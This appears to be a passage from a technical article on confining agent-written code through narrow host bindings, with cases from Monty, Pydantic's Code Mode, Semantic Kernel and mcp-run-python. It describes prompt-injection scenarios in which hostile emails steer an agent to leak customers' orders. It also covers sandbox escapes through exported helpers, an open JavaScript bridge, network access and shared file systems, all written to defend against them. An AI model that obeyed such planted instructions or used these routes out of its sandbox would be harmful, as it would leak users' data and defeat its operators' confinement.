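Rebuilding also cuts the element off from the rest of the document. A real BeautifulSoup element has a reference to its parent, through which code can reach the whole document. The record is built from the element's own HTML, so it holds only the element and what is inside it. Caja needed a virtual document to isolate elements this way on a live page.

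The drawback is repeated parsing. If a program steps down through ten nested elements that each contain most of a 1 MB page, the host parses nearly 10 MB. The host should therefore limit the size of the HTML it accepts, particularly since agent code can pass in HTML it wrote itself.

The same method doesn't work for Playwright, which controls a web browser. A page may be logged in to a site or have a half-completed form, and its HTML doesn't capture that. Pydantic found that opening a new page for every call would be too slow or disruptive, so its binding keeps the live pages in a dictionary on the host. It gives agent code a record with each page's address, title, HTML and a number that the host uses to find the page again. Mintlify's *Web scraper* lists methods on this record to open another address, click, fill in a field, read text and take a screenshot.

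Copying is the better default. A copied record gives the program no way to reach other host objects, needs no cleaning up and still works after the host saves and restores the program. Calls on Monty's wrapped objects fail after a restore, because the saved program doesn't include the host's table of them. A developer who keeps a separate table of handles has to save or rebuild that table as well. Keeping the object makes sense when it has state that a copy would lose, or when rebuilding it takes too much work.

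### When a handle comes back

A handle that agent code returns must be one that the host issued to this session, and agent code must not be able to alter it to name an object that the session never received.

Pydantic's Playwright binding doesn't establish either. The number is Python's `id()` of the page, which in CPython is the object's memory address. The host looks up whatever number the record contains in one dictionary shared by the whole process. This is harmless in a script that runs one agent for one person. On a server with many users, a program that supplied the number from another user's session would get that user's browser page, with their logins.

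The policy wrappers fixed this. Each wrapper has a random identifier that doesn't depend on a memory address, and the host looks it up in a per-session table. Monty also sends the identifier separately from the call's arguments, so ordinary agent code has no identifier field to edit.

A developer who writes a handle table by hand can meet both conditions by giving each session a new table that holds only what that session has received. The handles can then be small integers. If agent code changes a 3 to a 4, it gets either a message it already had or an error.

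If all sessions share one table, the tokens have to be random and long, about 128 bits, and the host should also record which session each belongs to. Randomness prevents guessing, but a program might still leak a token by printing it to a log or writing it into a draft. The session check makes a leaked token useless in other sessions. A database key or a file path should never serve as a handle without one of these checks, because agent code can type a different key or path.

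After finding the entry, the host should check that the object is the kind the function expects, that nobody has closed or revoked it, and that the handle permits the function's action.

Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, has most of these checks built in. Its handles contain a 32-bit number that the sandboxed program can't forge. According to Wasmtime's *Struct Resource*, converting a general handle to a particular type fails if the type is wrong or the handle is no longer valid. If the handle belongs to a different store, which is Wasmtime's container for a group of running programs and their data, the host stops with a panic. This is acceptable because only a bug in the host could cause that mismatch. In Monty, however, agent code can pass any integer to a host function, so a failed lookup has to produce an ordinary error instead of a crash.

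### Arguments and results

The wrapper in the earlier sketch limits agent code to three methods, but it passes their arguments straight to the client. Agent code can still search every folder and address a draft to anyone.

Pydantic's documentation illustrates its wrappers with a bank account on which agent code may call `withdraw` but not `close`. The `withdraw` method subtracts whatever amount it receives, so a negative amount raises the balance. A real account class would presumably reject negative amounts, but the wrapper's list of allowed methods can't prevent such a call, because `withdraw` is on the list.

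For the shop, plain functions fit better, because they can enforce the limits from the first step:

```python
def make_mail_tools(client):
    issued = {}                       # a new table for each session

    def find(handle):
        if type(handle) is not int or handle not in issued:
            raise ValueError("unknown message")
        return issued[handle]

    def search(words):
        check_text(words, longest=200)
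        results = []
        for message in client.search("in:Support " + words, limit=50):
            if message.folder != "Support":
                continue
            handle = len(issued) + 1
            issued[handle] = message
            results.append({"handle": handle,
                            "sender": message.sender,
                            "subject": message.subject})
        return results

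    def read(handle):
        return find(handle).body[:20_000]

    def draft(handle, body):
        check_text(body, longest=5_000)
        message = find(handle)
        client.draft(to=message.sender,
                     subject="Re: " + message.subject,
                     body=body)

    return {"search": search, "read": read, "draft": draft}
```

Here `check_text` raises an error unless its argument is a string within the limit. That isn't enough for `search`, because the mail server treats the text as a query. Agent code could include an operator such as `OR in:Private`, which passes the check because it is a string of fewer than 200 characters. The developer can check the folder of each message that comes back, which works for any query. This is simpler than trying to recognise every operator, because the list of operators would depend on the server and might change.

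`read` takes a handle rather than the server's message number. With message numbers, agent code could skip `search`, count up from 1 and read every message in the account.

`draft` takes no recipient. The host gets the address from the message, so hostile text in an email can't direct a reply to a third party. But if an attacker writes to the shop, the reply would go to the attacker, and the planted instructions may ask for it to include other customers' orders. Only the employee who checks the drafts could then stop the leak. The developer could instead start a separate session for each customer and have `search` return only that customer's mail, so that the agent can't see anyone else's orders.

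Agent code receives dictionaries, text and integers as results. `draft` discards the `Draft` object, which the task doesn't need, and returns nothing. The live messages stay in the `issued` table, which grows by up to 50 entries with each search. Pydantic's *Code Mode*, a guide to running an agent's tools through Monty, gives a default of 1,000 suspensions per session, which would limit the table to 50,000 entries. A developer who wants a lower limit can cap the table directly, and should also cap the number of drafts.

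Wrappers can also enforce limits of this kind. Pydantic's *Examples* describes an agent that reads an untidy Excel workbook through the objects of `openpyxl`, a spreadsheet library. The wrappers expose the cells, rows and sheets of the one open workbook and limit how many rows and columns a single call can make the host allocate. A workbook has many harmless members, so wrapping its objects is much faster than writing a plain function for each member.

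### Credentials

The three functions use `client`, and through it the access token, but agent code in Monty can't look inside them to get either.

Developers sometimes give a tool a `token` parameter because the library's own function has one. The model's prompt must then include the token so that the model can write the call, and any text the model produces may contain it. The host should attach the credential when it creates the function, as `make_mail_tools` does. Pydantic's weather tools achieve the same effect by taking the host's web client from a context object that the framework passes in, so the model's program supplies only the place or the coordinates.

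An account number needs the same treatment. If agent code says which user it is acting for, it can name a different user.

The host's own token should be limited too, like the database account that can read only the orders table. If the mail provider issues tokens that can read mail and save drafts but not send, the shop should use one.

Data can also contain credentials. An ordinary mailbox holds password-reset links and login codes, so a `read` function that covers the whole mailbox could let an attacker take over accounts on other sites. This is another reason to limit the agent to one folder.

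### The stubs the model sees

A type stub is a declaration that gives a function's name, parameters and return type without its body. For the shop's tools, the stubs are:

```python
from typing import TypedDict

class Found(TypedDict):
    handle: int
    sender: str
    subject: str

def search(words: str) -> list[Found]:
    """Find up to 50 messages in the Support folder."""

def read(handle: int) -> str:
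    """Return the text of a message that search found."""

def draft(handle: int, body: str) -> None:
    """Save a reply to the sender. An employee will send it."""
```

Pydantic's *Type Checking* recommends giving the same declarations to the model in its prompt and to the type checker that comes with Monty. If the model passes text where `read` expects an integer, the checker rejects the program before any of it runs, and the host can return the error to the model so it can try again. Precise types help because if `search` returned dictionaries whose values could be integers or text, the checker would reject even a correct call to `read`.

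The type checker can improve programs, but the host can't rely on it for security. It is off by default and runs only before the program starts. It doesn't check code that the program builds as text and runs with `eval` or `exec`, and Monty doesn't enforce type declarations at run time. Host functions therefore have to check their arguments even when the checker is on. Agent code can also call any host function left out of the stubs if the agent guesses its name.

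The developer should write the stubs from the bindings, not from the library. Stubs generated from `MailClient` would describe twelve methods, nine of which would fail, and the model would waste attempts on them. The descriptions also need a trusted author. Pydantic's Code Mode copies tool names and descriptions, including those from outside servers, into the model's instructions, and Pydantic warns developers to connect only servers they trust.

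Large tool sets may not fit in a prompt. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, Code Mode gives the model only the names of the connected services, such as `github` or `stripe`, and leaves out their full lists of methods.

### When the library changes

Suppose the mail library's next version adds `forward(message_id, to)` to the client, and the shop installs the update without editing the bindings. How many methods or functions agent code can then call depends on how the developer exposed the client.

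| How the developer exposed the client | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole client, shared with agent code | 19 | 20 |
| Deny-list on the client only, with live messages as results | 19 | 20 |
| Deny-list that covers messages and drafts too | 3 | 4 |
| Monty wrapper with `allowed_methods='all'` and no hook | 12 | 13 |
| Allow-list of `search`, `read` and `draft`, with copied or wrapped results | 3 | 3 |

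The thorough deny-list contains fifteen names: nine methods and `session` on the client, `client` and two methods on messages, and two methods on drafts. The allow-list contains three names, plus the fields of a result. Until the update, both lists give agent code the same three operations.

Before the update, agent code could read mail but couldn't send any, and drafts waited for an employee to send them. The fourth operation lets agent code send any message it can find to any address with a single call. The deny-list still blocks everything its author meant it to block, but it doesn't block this operation.

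The plain functions also limit which arguments agent code can pass, which a wrapper's allow-list does not. Suppose the update also gives the library's `draft` method an optional `send_now` argument. Monty passes a program's arguments through to a permitted method, so a wrapper that lists `draft` would let agent code send mail, even though the count would stay at three. The shop's own `draft` function accepts only a handle and a body, so agent code can't supply the new argument.

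Existing systems offer both kinds of list, often with a permissive default. In Cloudflare's system, once a developer makes a class available for calls from other programs, any public method added to it later is available too. Pydantic's Code Mode lets a developer select tools by name, as in `tools=['search', 'fetch']`, or with a rule, and its documentation gives the example of a rule that accepts everything except one dangerous tool. By default, Code Mode includes all eligible tools. The model can still call unselected tools directly, outside the program, so to withhold a tool, the developer has to leave it out of the agent.

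### How narrow a tool should be

Counting operations doesn't show how much each one can do. Pydantic writes, "`read_customer(id)` is a tool; `read_file(path)` is a filesystem." Each is one function with one argument, so they count equally.

Even `read_customer(id)` may be too broad. If the shop has 40,000 customers with numbered records, a short loop can request all of them. Pydantic's Code Mode stops a program after 100 tool calls by default, which limits how many records it can read but not which ones. If each session deals with one customer, the host can offer `read_customer()` with no argument and supply the ID itself.

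Narrow tools take work to write and maintain, and they limit the agent to what their author foresaw. Pydantic's experience supports both points. Its article on the web scraper called the hand-built records for BeautifulSoup and Playwright "uglier than it should be", and said that agents with only ordinary tool calls often can't do work that coding agents do routinely.

The policy wrappers have since removed some of the work, as the spreadsheet example shows. Another of Pydantic's examples gives agent code one function that sends commands to the Chrome browser, and an allow-list of commands stops the browser from accessing the host's files. This takes much less work than writing a function for each command, but the developer still has to know what every listed command can do with every argument.

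The complaint about limits is weaker for agent code than for tool calls, because a program can combine narrow functions in ways their author never planned. With `search` and `read`, an agent can work out which customers wrote twice this month or which product draws the most complaints, without a separate tool for either question. It still can't send mail or open other folders, which is what the shop wanted to prevent.

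For some tasks, nobody can list in advance what the agent will need. An agent that repairs software may have to run any command and edit any file in a project. Narrow bindings would severely limit it, and the developer would do better to give it a container with a copy of the project and no credentials.

Developers can put their effort where mistakes are hardest to undo. Functions that send, pay, delete or publish should take narrow arguments and probably require a person's approval. Functions that only read can often be broader, provided that agent code has no way to send what it reads to a stranger. The shop could let its agent search three more folders at little risk while an employee approves every reply. Binding `forward` would raise that risk, because the agent could then send what it finds to a stranger.

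## Binding mistakes that give authority back

The shop's developer chose each binding on purpose, but developers also give agent code authority without meaning to, often in a line of code that looks routine.

### A helper exported as a tool

Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents, keeps a registry of tools. Once a developer marks a method as a tool, the model can call it by name and choose its arguments. The marked method is a host binding and runs with the application's full authority, even though the model only makes single calls and doesn't write a program for an interpreter to run.

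The toolkit's `SessionsPythonPlugin` sends the model's Python programs to a sandbox on another machine. It also has methods that upload files to the sandbox and download files from it. The download method was meant for the application's own code, but Microsoft accidentally exported it as a tool. One of its arguments is a path on the application's machine, so the model could write a file wherever the application could, even if the sandbox worked correctly.

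Permission to write files can become permission to run programs. Pydantic's *Filesystem & OS* tells developers to treat any file that agent code has written as untrusted, and notes that common tools load some files, such as build files and version-control hooks, without an explicit import. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 9.9 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which rated the technical impact as total but listed no exploitation as of February.

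Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0. Developers who couldn't upgrade could add a filter that permits upload and download calls only for listed local paths. The filter covers only those two methods, so it wouldn't catch another helper exported the same way. Exporting the method to the model matters more than how it handles paths, although both the filter and INCIBE's classification of the flaw as path traversal focus on the path. If a task never needs to save files on the host, the model shouldn't have the method at all, however well it checks its paths.

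A reviewer reading the plugin's source could easily miss the mistake, because the marker looks the same on a helper as on an intended tool. It is easier to spot in the list of tools the model receives, where a parameter called `localFilePath` should make a reviewer suspicious. The mistake has no visible effect until the model calls the method, which may never happen in normal use.

### A bridge between two languages

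Before Monty, Pydantic published mcp-run-python, a server that ran Python code for agents. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) The server used Pyodide inside Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

As in Figma's plugin system, WebAssembly kept the guest's objects in their own block of memory. But Pyodide also has a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects. Pyodide's *Python API* lists the global JavaScript scope and Pyodide itself as JavaScript modules that Python programs can import by default. In a web page, importing the global scope lets a Python program change what the page displays, but on a server it gives the program access to the host's global scope.

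According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), agent code could change the global JavaScript environment, interact with the process running the server, and replace the server's registered tools. Any other program that later called the server's file-reading tool might then get a malicious version under the same name, while the server appeared to work normally.

The host's global object was thus one of the initial bindings *B*, although the server's developers never listed it. A reviewer who reads only the bindings that a developer wrote will miss this kind of fault, so the reviewer also has to find out what the interpreter provides by default. Pyodide's `jsglobals` option sets which object Python sees as the global scope, and Pyodide's *JavaScript API* gives the whole scope as the default. Passing a small object would narrow that module, but the developer would still have to deal with the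 other one.

On January 30, 2026, ten days before GitLab published its entry, Pydantic archived the project instead of trying to repair the bridge. In the *MCP Run Python* notice, Pydantic says there is no safe way to run Python in Pyodide with reasonable latency and directs people to Monty. A fresh, locked-down process for each program would presumably have been safer, but Pyodide starts slowly in Deno.

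### Network access left on

Deno can deny a program network access, but mcp-run-python started with it enabled. MagicSlides' *Python Sandbox* (2025), which reproduces an early description of the project, explains that Pyodide needed network access to download Python's standard library and packages. Deno grants the permission to the whole process, so agent code had it too.

The permission included the loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026), agent code could therefore send requests to local APIs, databases and cloud metadata services, which give a cloud machine information about itself and sometimes credentials. Many local services accept requests from their own machine without a password because their developers assumed that only trusted programs would run there.

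This fault is in the command that starts the server, not in the bindings, so a reviewer has to read that command too. Kodem's *CVE-2026-25904* advises removing or narrowing Deno's network permission, or moving the code to a container without a network. A developer who needs packages could download them in a separate step and then start the interpreter with the network off.

GitLab lists no fixed version for either flaw and scores both at 5.8, although its entry on the open bridge describes that flaw as critical. Both scores are based on an attack that is hard to carry out, requires user action and does limited damage. A score of 5.8 seems too low for a server meant to run programs from models that may have read hostile text.

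### A file system that outlived its request

Monty's `OSAccess` gives agent code a virtual file system that normally exists only in the host's memory. The Hack Monty server used it in the first round of the contest, and Pydantic reports that entrants could write a file in one request and read it in another. One entrant wrote a file at the path where the secret was supposed to be, and several others read it and thought they had won.

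The entrants couldn't reach any real file or secret this way, but strangers' programs could now leave data for each other. In a product with many customers, one customer's program could read what another's had saved. It could also leave text that another customer's agent might read and treat as instructions.

Monty discards a session's variables when the session ends, but these files weren't part of the session. When agent code writes to a `MemoryFile`, the standard file type in `OSAccess`, the host updates its own object. The server probably created one `OSAccess` object and passed it to every request, but this is a guess because Pydantic keeps the server's code private.

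The interface makes such sharing easy, which may be why its own author misused it. A developer passes in a finished file system object, so reusing one takes less code than creating one for each session, and both versions pass any test that makes a single request. An interface that instead took a function for creating the file system, and called it once per session, would make accidental sharing much harder.

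Pydantic hardened the contest server after the report. Directories that a developer mounts in Monty don't have this fault by default. According to Pydantic's *Filesystem Access*, Monty holds writes in a temporary in-memory overlay and starts each run of agent code with a fresh one.

A reviewer can find similar faults by looking for anything that agent code can change and that the host creates outside the function that starts a session. Caches are obvious candidates, but Python's default arguments are easier to overlook. If a host function has a parameter `seen=[]`, Python creates that list once and reuses it in every call that doesn't supply another.

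### A method that returns the real object

The examples from here on use an imaginary order system. They assume an interpreter that shares Python objects with the host but blocks access to attributes whose names begin with an underscore. Suppose the host's `orders` object can count, filter and delete orders, and a developer writes a wrapper to make it read-only.

```python
class OrderReader:
    def __init__(self, orders):
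        self._orders = orders

    def count(self):
        return self._orders.count()

    def since(self, date):
        return self._orders.since(date)
```

The wrapper has no method that deletes anything. But `since` returns a smaller collection of the same class as the original, and that collection has every method the developer left out. Agent code can therefore delete all the orders it can select by date. The repair is to wrap the result:

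```python
    def since(self, date):
        return OrderReader(self._orders.since(date))
```

The fault is hard to notice in use because the real collection does everything the wrapper should do. A program that filters and counts orders gives the right answer with either version. In review, the names of the wrapper's methods look harmless, so the reviewer has to check the type of the value each method returns.

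Some values leave a wrapper without an ordinary method call. A loop over the wrapper yields items, which may be live orders. In a `with` statement, the program receives whatever the object's `__enter__` method returns. Many objects return themselves from `__enter__`, so a wrapper that forwards the call to the real object gives the program that object.

In Monty, `since` would fail, because its result is a host object without a policy. The developer would then have to choose one.

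### Callbacks and exceptions that carry objects inward

Checking return values still misses objects that arrive by other routes. The following host function returns nothing:

```python
def for_each_order(action):
    for order in orders:
        action(order)
```

If agent code supplies `action`, it receives every live order as an argument, along with anything the order refers to, such as a database session. The developer can pass a record with named fields instead:

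```python
        action({"id": order.id, "total": order.total})
```

A reviewer should look for every parameter that the host might call, including those it passes to a library. Suppose a host function lets agent code choose how to sort orders by accepting a `key` function. If the host passes that function to Python's `sorted`, Python calls it with each order. The host function contains no visible call to agent code, and it may return only copied records.

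Exceptions can carry objects in the same way. A developer might attach an order to an error so that the rest of the application can log it:

```python
class AlreadyShipped(Exception):
    def __init__(self, order):
        super().__init__("order already shipped")
        self.order = order
```

A host function `cancel(order_id)` accepts text and returns nothing, so its signature looks safe. But if it raises an exception that exposes the live `order` object, agent code can catch the exception and use that object. A developer who tests only successful cancellations won't see the fault.

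Python itself also attaches objects to some exceptions. Since version 3.10, the `AttributeError` raised by a failed attribute read has had an `obj` attribute that refers to the object being read. A misspelled attribute name in a host function can therefore expose a host object to agent code, even if the project defines no exception classes.

The host can stop both routes by catching every ordinary exception at the boundary and raising a new one that contains only text.

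```python
def call_safely(function, *args):
    try:
        return function(*args)
    except Exception as error:
        kind = type(error).__name__
    raise ToolError(kind)
```

The last line is outside the `except` block because Python would otherwise link the new exception to the old one. Adding `from None` wouldn't remove the link, only hide the old exception from printed error reports. The new exception still has a traceback, so an interpreter that shares objects must also block reads of traceback attributes.

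Monty prevents both faults, because agent code's functions and the host's exceptions never cross the boundary as live objects.

### A list that both sides can change

Developers often treat a list of strings as plain data. The strings can't change, but the list can.

```python
visible = ["Support"]

def list_folders():
    return visible

def read_folder(name):
    if name not in visible:
        raise ToolError("unknown folder")
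    return copy_messages(name)
```

`list_folders` returns the same list that `read_folder` uses for its check. Agent code that can add an entry to that list can read any folder in the mailbox. The developer can prevent this by returning a copy, `list(visible)`, or by storing the names in a tuple, which is immutable.

This fault sometimes shows up as an ordinary bug. A benign program may remove each folder from the list after processing it, and the next call to `read_folder` then fails for no apparent reason. Restoring the list before each call stops these failures but doesn't remove the vulnerability.

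The host also needs to copy lists from agent code, just as it needs to copy the orders that agent code submits to the queue. Suppose a host function checks that a list of refunds totals no more than $100, then stores the list for an overnight job. Agent code can raise the amounts after the check unless the function copies the list first, then checks and stores the copy.

The copy has to include each refund as well as the list. `list(refunds)` makes a new list, but if each refund is a dictionary, the new list contains the same dictionaries. Python's `deepcopy` copies the dictionaries too, but it lets an object's class define how to copy it, so in a shared-object interpreter it may run agent code. It's safer for the host to check that each order number is text and each amount is a number, then build each refund again from the fields it expects.

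Monty copies lists and dictionaries in both directions, which prevents all of this. Its Python package also copies the dictionary that defines a module for agent code, so later changes to the original don't add anything to the module.

### A function that accepts any path or URL

A developer who knows that `read_file(path)` is too broad may try to limit it with a check:

```python
def read_report(path):
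    if not path.startswith("/data"):
        raise ToolError("outside the data folder")
    return open(path).read()
```

Pydantic warns against this form of check because it accepts `/database` when only `/data` is permitted. The developer can instead resolve any `..` and then compare whole path components, but a symbolic link inside the permitted directory can still lead out of it. If the host checks a path and opens it in separate steps, another program may also change what the path refers to in between.

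Faults like this one are common. CIRCL's *CWE-22*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, counts 13,128 known path traversal vulnerabilities, in which a program fails to keep a path inside its intended directory. Security courses teach the underlying problem as the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on a name that somebody else chose. In an example from UC Riverside, a university's web server receives a request for a student's page and serves the password file, because the page is a link to that file. The server is allowed to read both files, and the name alone doesn't show which one the student is allowed to share.

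If the agent needs only a few files, the developer can avoid paths entirely:

```python
REPORTS = {"sales": sales_file, "stock": stock_file}

def read_report(name):
    return REPORTS[name].read_text()
```

Agent code can pass any string to this function, but only two strings lead to a file. For a whole directory, a mount is better than a handwritten function. Monty's mounts resolve paths relative to an open directory and open only regular files. Monty also rejects a run that mounts both a directory and another directory inside it. If the outer mount allowed writing and the inner one didn't, agent code could change the protected files through the outer path. A developer who writes two file functions can easily create the same overlap.

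Mounts can fail as well. BoxLite, a sandbox service that runs untrusted code in small virtual machines, lets the host share a directory as read-only. A May 2026 advisory in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reports that code in the virtual machine could modify files in a directory shared this way. A virtual machine is a much stronger barrier than an interpreter, but sharing a directory deliberately gives the code inside access to host files.

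A function that fetches any URL gives agent code the host's position on the network, so the code can reach the same local services as in mcp-run-python. The host has to check the IP address it connects to, not just the host name, because a public name can resolve to an internal address. It has to check again after each redirect, because a permitted site can redirect the request elsewhere.

A function meant only to download pages can also send data. Agent code can put a customer's name or a password in the address it requests, and whoever runs the server at that address receives it. The code can leak everything else it can read in the same way.

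Where possible, the function should accept an identifier, such as a product code, and the host should build the URL from it. If a research agent needs to open any public page, the host can send its requests through a separate machine that holds no credentials and can't connect to the internal network. This protects the internal services but doesn't stop the agent from leaking data through its requests, so an agent with such a function shouldn't also hold private data.

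### Which part failed

Some of these faults would have been impossible in an interpreter that starts with no outside access, copies data, and refuses host objects that have no policy. Monty has these rules, so the last column of the table shows whether they would have prevented each fault.

| Case | What failed | Would Monty's rules have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the smolagents executor | Interpreter | Yes |
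| Memory fault in Monty | Interpreter | No; Monty already had the rules |
| Open JavaScript bridge | Granted module | Yes |
| Access to the local network | Permission granted to the process | Yes |
| Semantic Kernel's download helper | Granted function | No |
| `OSAccess` shared between requests | Granted object | No |
| BoxLite's read-only directory | Wrapper | No |
| Method that returns the real object | Wrapper | Yes |
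| Callback or exception that carries an object | Wrapper | Yes |
| List that both sides can change | Wrapper | Yes |
| Function that accepts any path or URL | Granted function | No |

The rules would have prevented six of the eleven cases. This fraction isn't an estimate of how often the rules help, because some of the cases are constructed and the rest were publicly reported. Companies rarely publish flaws in bindings they wrote for their own use, so public records probably understate how often granted functions fail.

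The open bridge could go in a different row. GitLab attributes it to a lack of isolation between Python and JavaScript, which suggests a fault in the interpreter. But Pyodide behaved as its documentation describes, and the server's developers left in place a module they could have restricted. The table's last column would be the same in either row.

Apart from the memory fault, every case that Monty's rules wouldn't have prevented involves files. The files are on the host's side, and agent code refers to them by name. These names are ordinary text, so an interpreter has no basis for blocking them.

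Where the rules do help, they mostly turn a silent leak into an error, and the developer still has to fix the error without reopening the leak. If a `since` method fails in Monty, the developer could write a conversion hook that wraps every returned object and permits `'all'` of its methods. That would remove the error but let agent code delete orders again.

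## Testing and reviewing a set of bindings

The read-only order wrapper with the faulty `since` method passes every test that filters and counts orders. These tests show that agent code can do its job. A reviewer also has to find out what else agent code can do, and a program can do part of that work.

### Walking the reachable set

A program can estimate the reachable set *R* by starting with the initial bindings and performing every operation the interpreter permits on each value it finds. It can then compare the results with a list that a person has approved.

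```python
def walk(bindings, samples, approved, max_steps):
    queue = [(name, value, 0) for name, value in bindings.items()]
    seen, unexpected = [], []
    while queue:
        path, value, steps = queue.pop(0)
        if is_plain_data(value) or any(value is s for s in seen):
            continue
        seen.append(value)
        if describe(value) not in approved:
            unexpected.append(path)
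        elif steps < max_steps:
            for step, result in permitted_steps(value, samples):
                queue.append((path + step, result, steps + 1))
    return unexpected
```

Here `describe` turns a value into one line of text, which gives the class and agent-readable members of an object, or the name and parameters of a function. `permitted_steps` reads each attribute of the value, loops over it, indexes it and calls it with developer-supplied sample arguments. It yields every result and every exception that agent code could catch. It has to use the interpreter's own operations because Python's `getattr` would show what the host can reach rather than what agent code can.

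Suppose the order system has two bindings. `orders` is the faulty wrapper, and `cancel` is the host function whose error carries a live order. The developer supplies one date for `since` and one order number for `cancel`, and approves `orders`, its two methods and `cancel`.

| Path | Description | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| `orders` | `OrderReader: count, since` | Yes |
| `cancel` | `cancel(order_id)` | Yes |
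| `orders.count` | `count()` | Yes |
| `orders.since` | `since(date)` | Yes |
| `cancel("A17")` | Nothing | Plain data |
| `orders.count()` | 212 | Plain data |
| `orders.since("2026-11-01")` | `Orders: count, delete, since` | No |

The walk reports the last path but doesn't follow it further, because doing so might call `delete`. Approved functions also have effects, and this walk has just cancelled order A17, so the developer should run the walk against a test database.

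Once the developer wraps the result of `since`, the walk reports nothing. Each call to `since` now creates a new wrapper with its own `since` method, so the walk would never end without the limit on steps.

The fault in `cancel` is still there. The walk missed it because order A17 hadn't shipped, so the function raised no error. If the developer adds a shipped order to the samples, `cancel` will raise an `AlreadyShipped` exception, and the walk will report it because its members include `order`.

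Nobody can supply every sample input, since even a function that accepts a code of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possible inputs. The order of calls can matter as well. The log that Taly and colleagues used as an example leaks only after a call that passes a method's name as the position, so a walk that tried only positions such as 0 and 1 would never trigger the leak.

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. The samples can include a function that records its arguments, so that the walk can examine whatever the host passes to a callback. This would expose `for_each_order`, which passes every live order to its callback and returns nothing. The developer can also call each function, alter the result, and call the function again. If the second result includes the change, as it would with `list_folders`, the host and agent code share one list.

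In Monty, the wrappers already list most of *R*, but a walk is still useful for wrappers that permit `'all'` and for conversion hooks, which choose a policy at runtime.

### A stored list of exposed members

The developer can save the walk's descriptions in a text file next to the source code, and have the build repeat the walk and fail if anything differs. Suppose the shop had wrapped its mail client with `'all'`. After the update that added `forward`, the build would stop and show this difference:

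```
  MailClient.export(path)
+ MailClient.forward(message_id, to)
  MailClient.list_contacts()
```

Someone then has to approve the new line or withhold the method. This gives a permissive binding some of the protection of an allow-list, as long as the build uses the same library versions as the deployed application.

The file should record parameters because a new optional argument can grant as much authority as a new method. If `draft` gained a `send_now` parameter, the file would show it. The file would not show the new option if `draft` accepted arbitrary keyword arguments, nor would it show that an existing argument had begun to accept a new kind of value.

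The check also depends on people reading the difference before accepting it, but many will just regenerate the file to make the build pass. Requiring a written reason beside each entry makes that a little harder. If the file is too long for anyone to read, the bindings are probably too broad.

### Negative tests

A negative test attempts something that agent code must not be able to do, and fails if the attempt works. The shop's mail tools create a separate table of handles for each session, so a handle from one session should be useless in another:

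```python
def test_handle_from_another_session():
    first = make_mail_tools(client)
    second = make_mail_tools(client)
    handle = first["search"]("refund")[0]["handle"]
    with raises(ValueError):
        second["read"](handle)
```

A test should check the host's state as well as the error. In Monty, the wrapped client's `draft` saves a draft even when its result fails to convert, so a test that checked only for the error would pass despite the saved draft.

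Negative tests can also pass for the wrong reason. If a developer writes a test to check that agent code can't read `session` but misspells the name, the test will pass even when agent code can read `session`. The test should first confirm that the host can read the member under the same name.

The developers of the DarpaBrowser, an experimental browser written in E, used the same kind of control on a larger scale. *Object capabilities and their benefits for web* (Koppmann, 2021) reports that they wrote a hostile page renderer and ran it in confined and unconfined versions of the browser. The renderer accessed valuable user data in the unconfined version, so its failure to do so in the confined one was evidence that the confinement worked.

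After somebody reports a fault, the new test should cover its cause. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* observes that patches to Java's sandbox often closed a specific hole without fixing the underlying problem. For the order wrapper, a test that agent code can't delete orders through the result of `since` would miss the same mistake in methods added later. Checking that no wrapper method returns an unwrapped host object covers `since` and those later methods.

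### Random tests of value conversion

Value conversion suits random testing because its correct behaviour is easy to state. A generator builds thousands of nested values, and for each one the test sends the value across the boundary and back and checks three things:

- The value comes back equal to the original, or the conversion refuses or changes it in a way the documentation describes.
- The two sides share no list, dictionary or other object that either could change.
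- The conversion stays within fixed limits on time and memory.

The last check matters because a value can be harmful without causing a crash. A test that detects only crashes would miss, for example, a small message that takes up far more memory once decoded.

The generator should favour awkward values, such as lists that contain themselves, enormous integers and subclasses of plain types. For example, BeautifulSoup returns text as `NavigableString`, a subclass of `str` whose instances refer to their parent element. If the conversion code identifies plain data with `isinstance(value, str)`, it lets the live object through. In a shared-object interpreter, agent code can then follow `parent` from the text to the rest of the document. The host can prevent this by building an ordinary string from the text. A generator that makes only Python's built-in types would never reveal the fault, so the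 developer should also test with values from the libraries that the host binds.

If 100,000 generated values pass, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 of the values this generator makes would fail. But an attacker chooses values deliberately and needs only one that fails.

### Proofs about a whole language

A proof can cover every program an agent could write, including those nobody thought to test. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly proved such a result for web pages that run programs from several untrusted sources. They wanted to know when the host can be sure that one program won't interfere with another.

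In slides of the same title, Taly explains the difficulty with two programs, one from Alice and one from Bob. Before anything runs, the host can check that the two programs have no authority in common. But Bob's program starts in the memory Alice's leaves behind, and Alice's may have changed what Bob's can reach. The goal is a check on the initial memory whose result holds for the whole run.

Let auth(*H*, *t*) be an overestimate of every read and write that program *t* can make when it starts with memory *H*. Suppose Alice's program *a* changes the memory from *H* to *K*. Maffeis and colleagues call a language authority safe if it guarantees two things about any other program *b*:

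- **Only connectivity begets connectivity.** If *a* writes to nothing that *b* has authority to read, then auth(*K*, *b*) = auth(*H*, *b*).
- **No authority amplification.** If *a* does write to something of that kind, then auth(*K*, *b*) ⊆ auth(*H*, *b*) ∪ auth(*H*, *a*) ∪ *N*, where *N* covers only memory that *a* created.

In an authority-safe language, checking the initial memory is enough. If no program starts with authority over anything forbidden or authority to write what a later program can read, the programs stay isolated throughout.

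The researchers then proved that capability safety implies authority safety. In a capability-safe language, all access comes from capabilities, and a capability's authority covers at most what is reachable by following references from it. Capability safety also limits how each capability's authority can change as programs run. A program's authority is the union of the authority of its capabilities, so these limits carry over to the program. The converse is false, because the researchers also defined a subset of JavaScript that is authority safe but isn't based on capabilities.

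They applied the theorem to the core of Cajita, the small language inside Caja. Cajita had no formal specification, so they worked out its rules from the published implementation and simplified them. Their result covers this design. It does not cover Caja's code or the translation of older programs into Cajita, and it assumes that programs run one after another.

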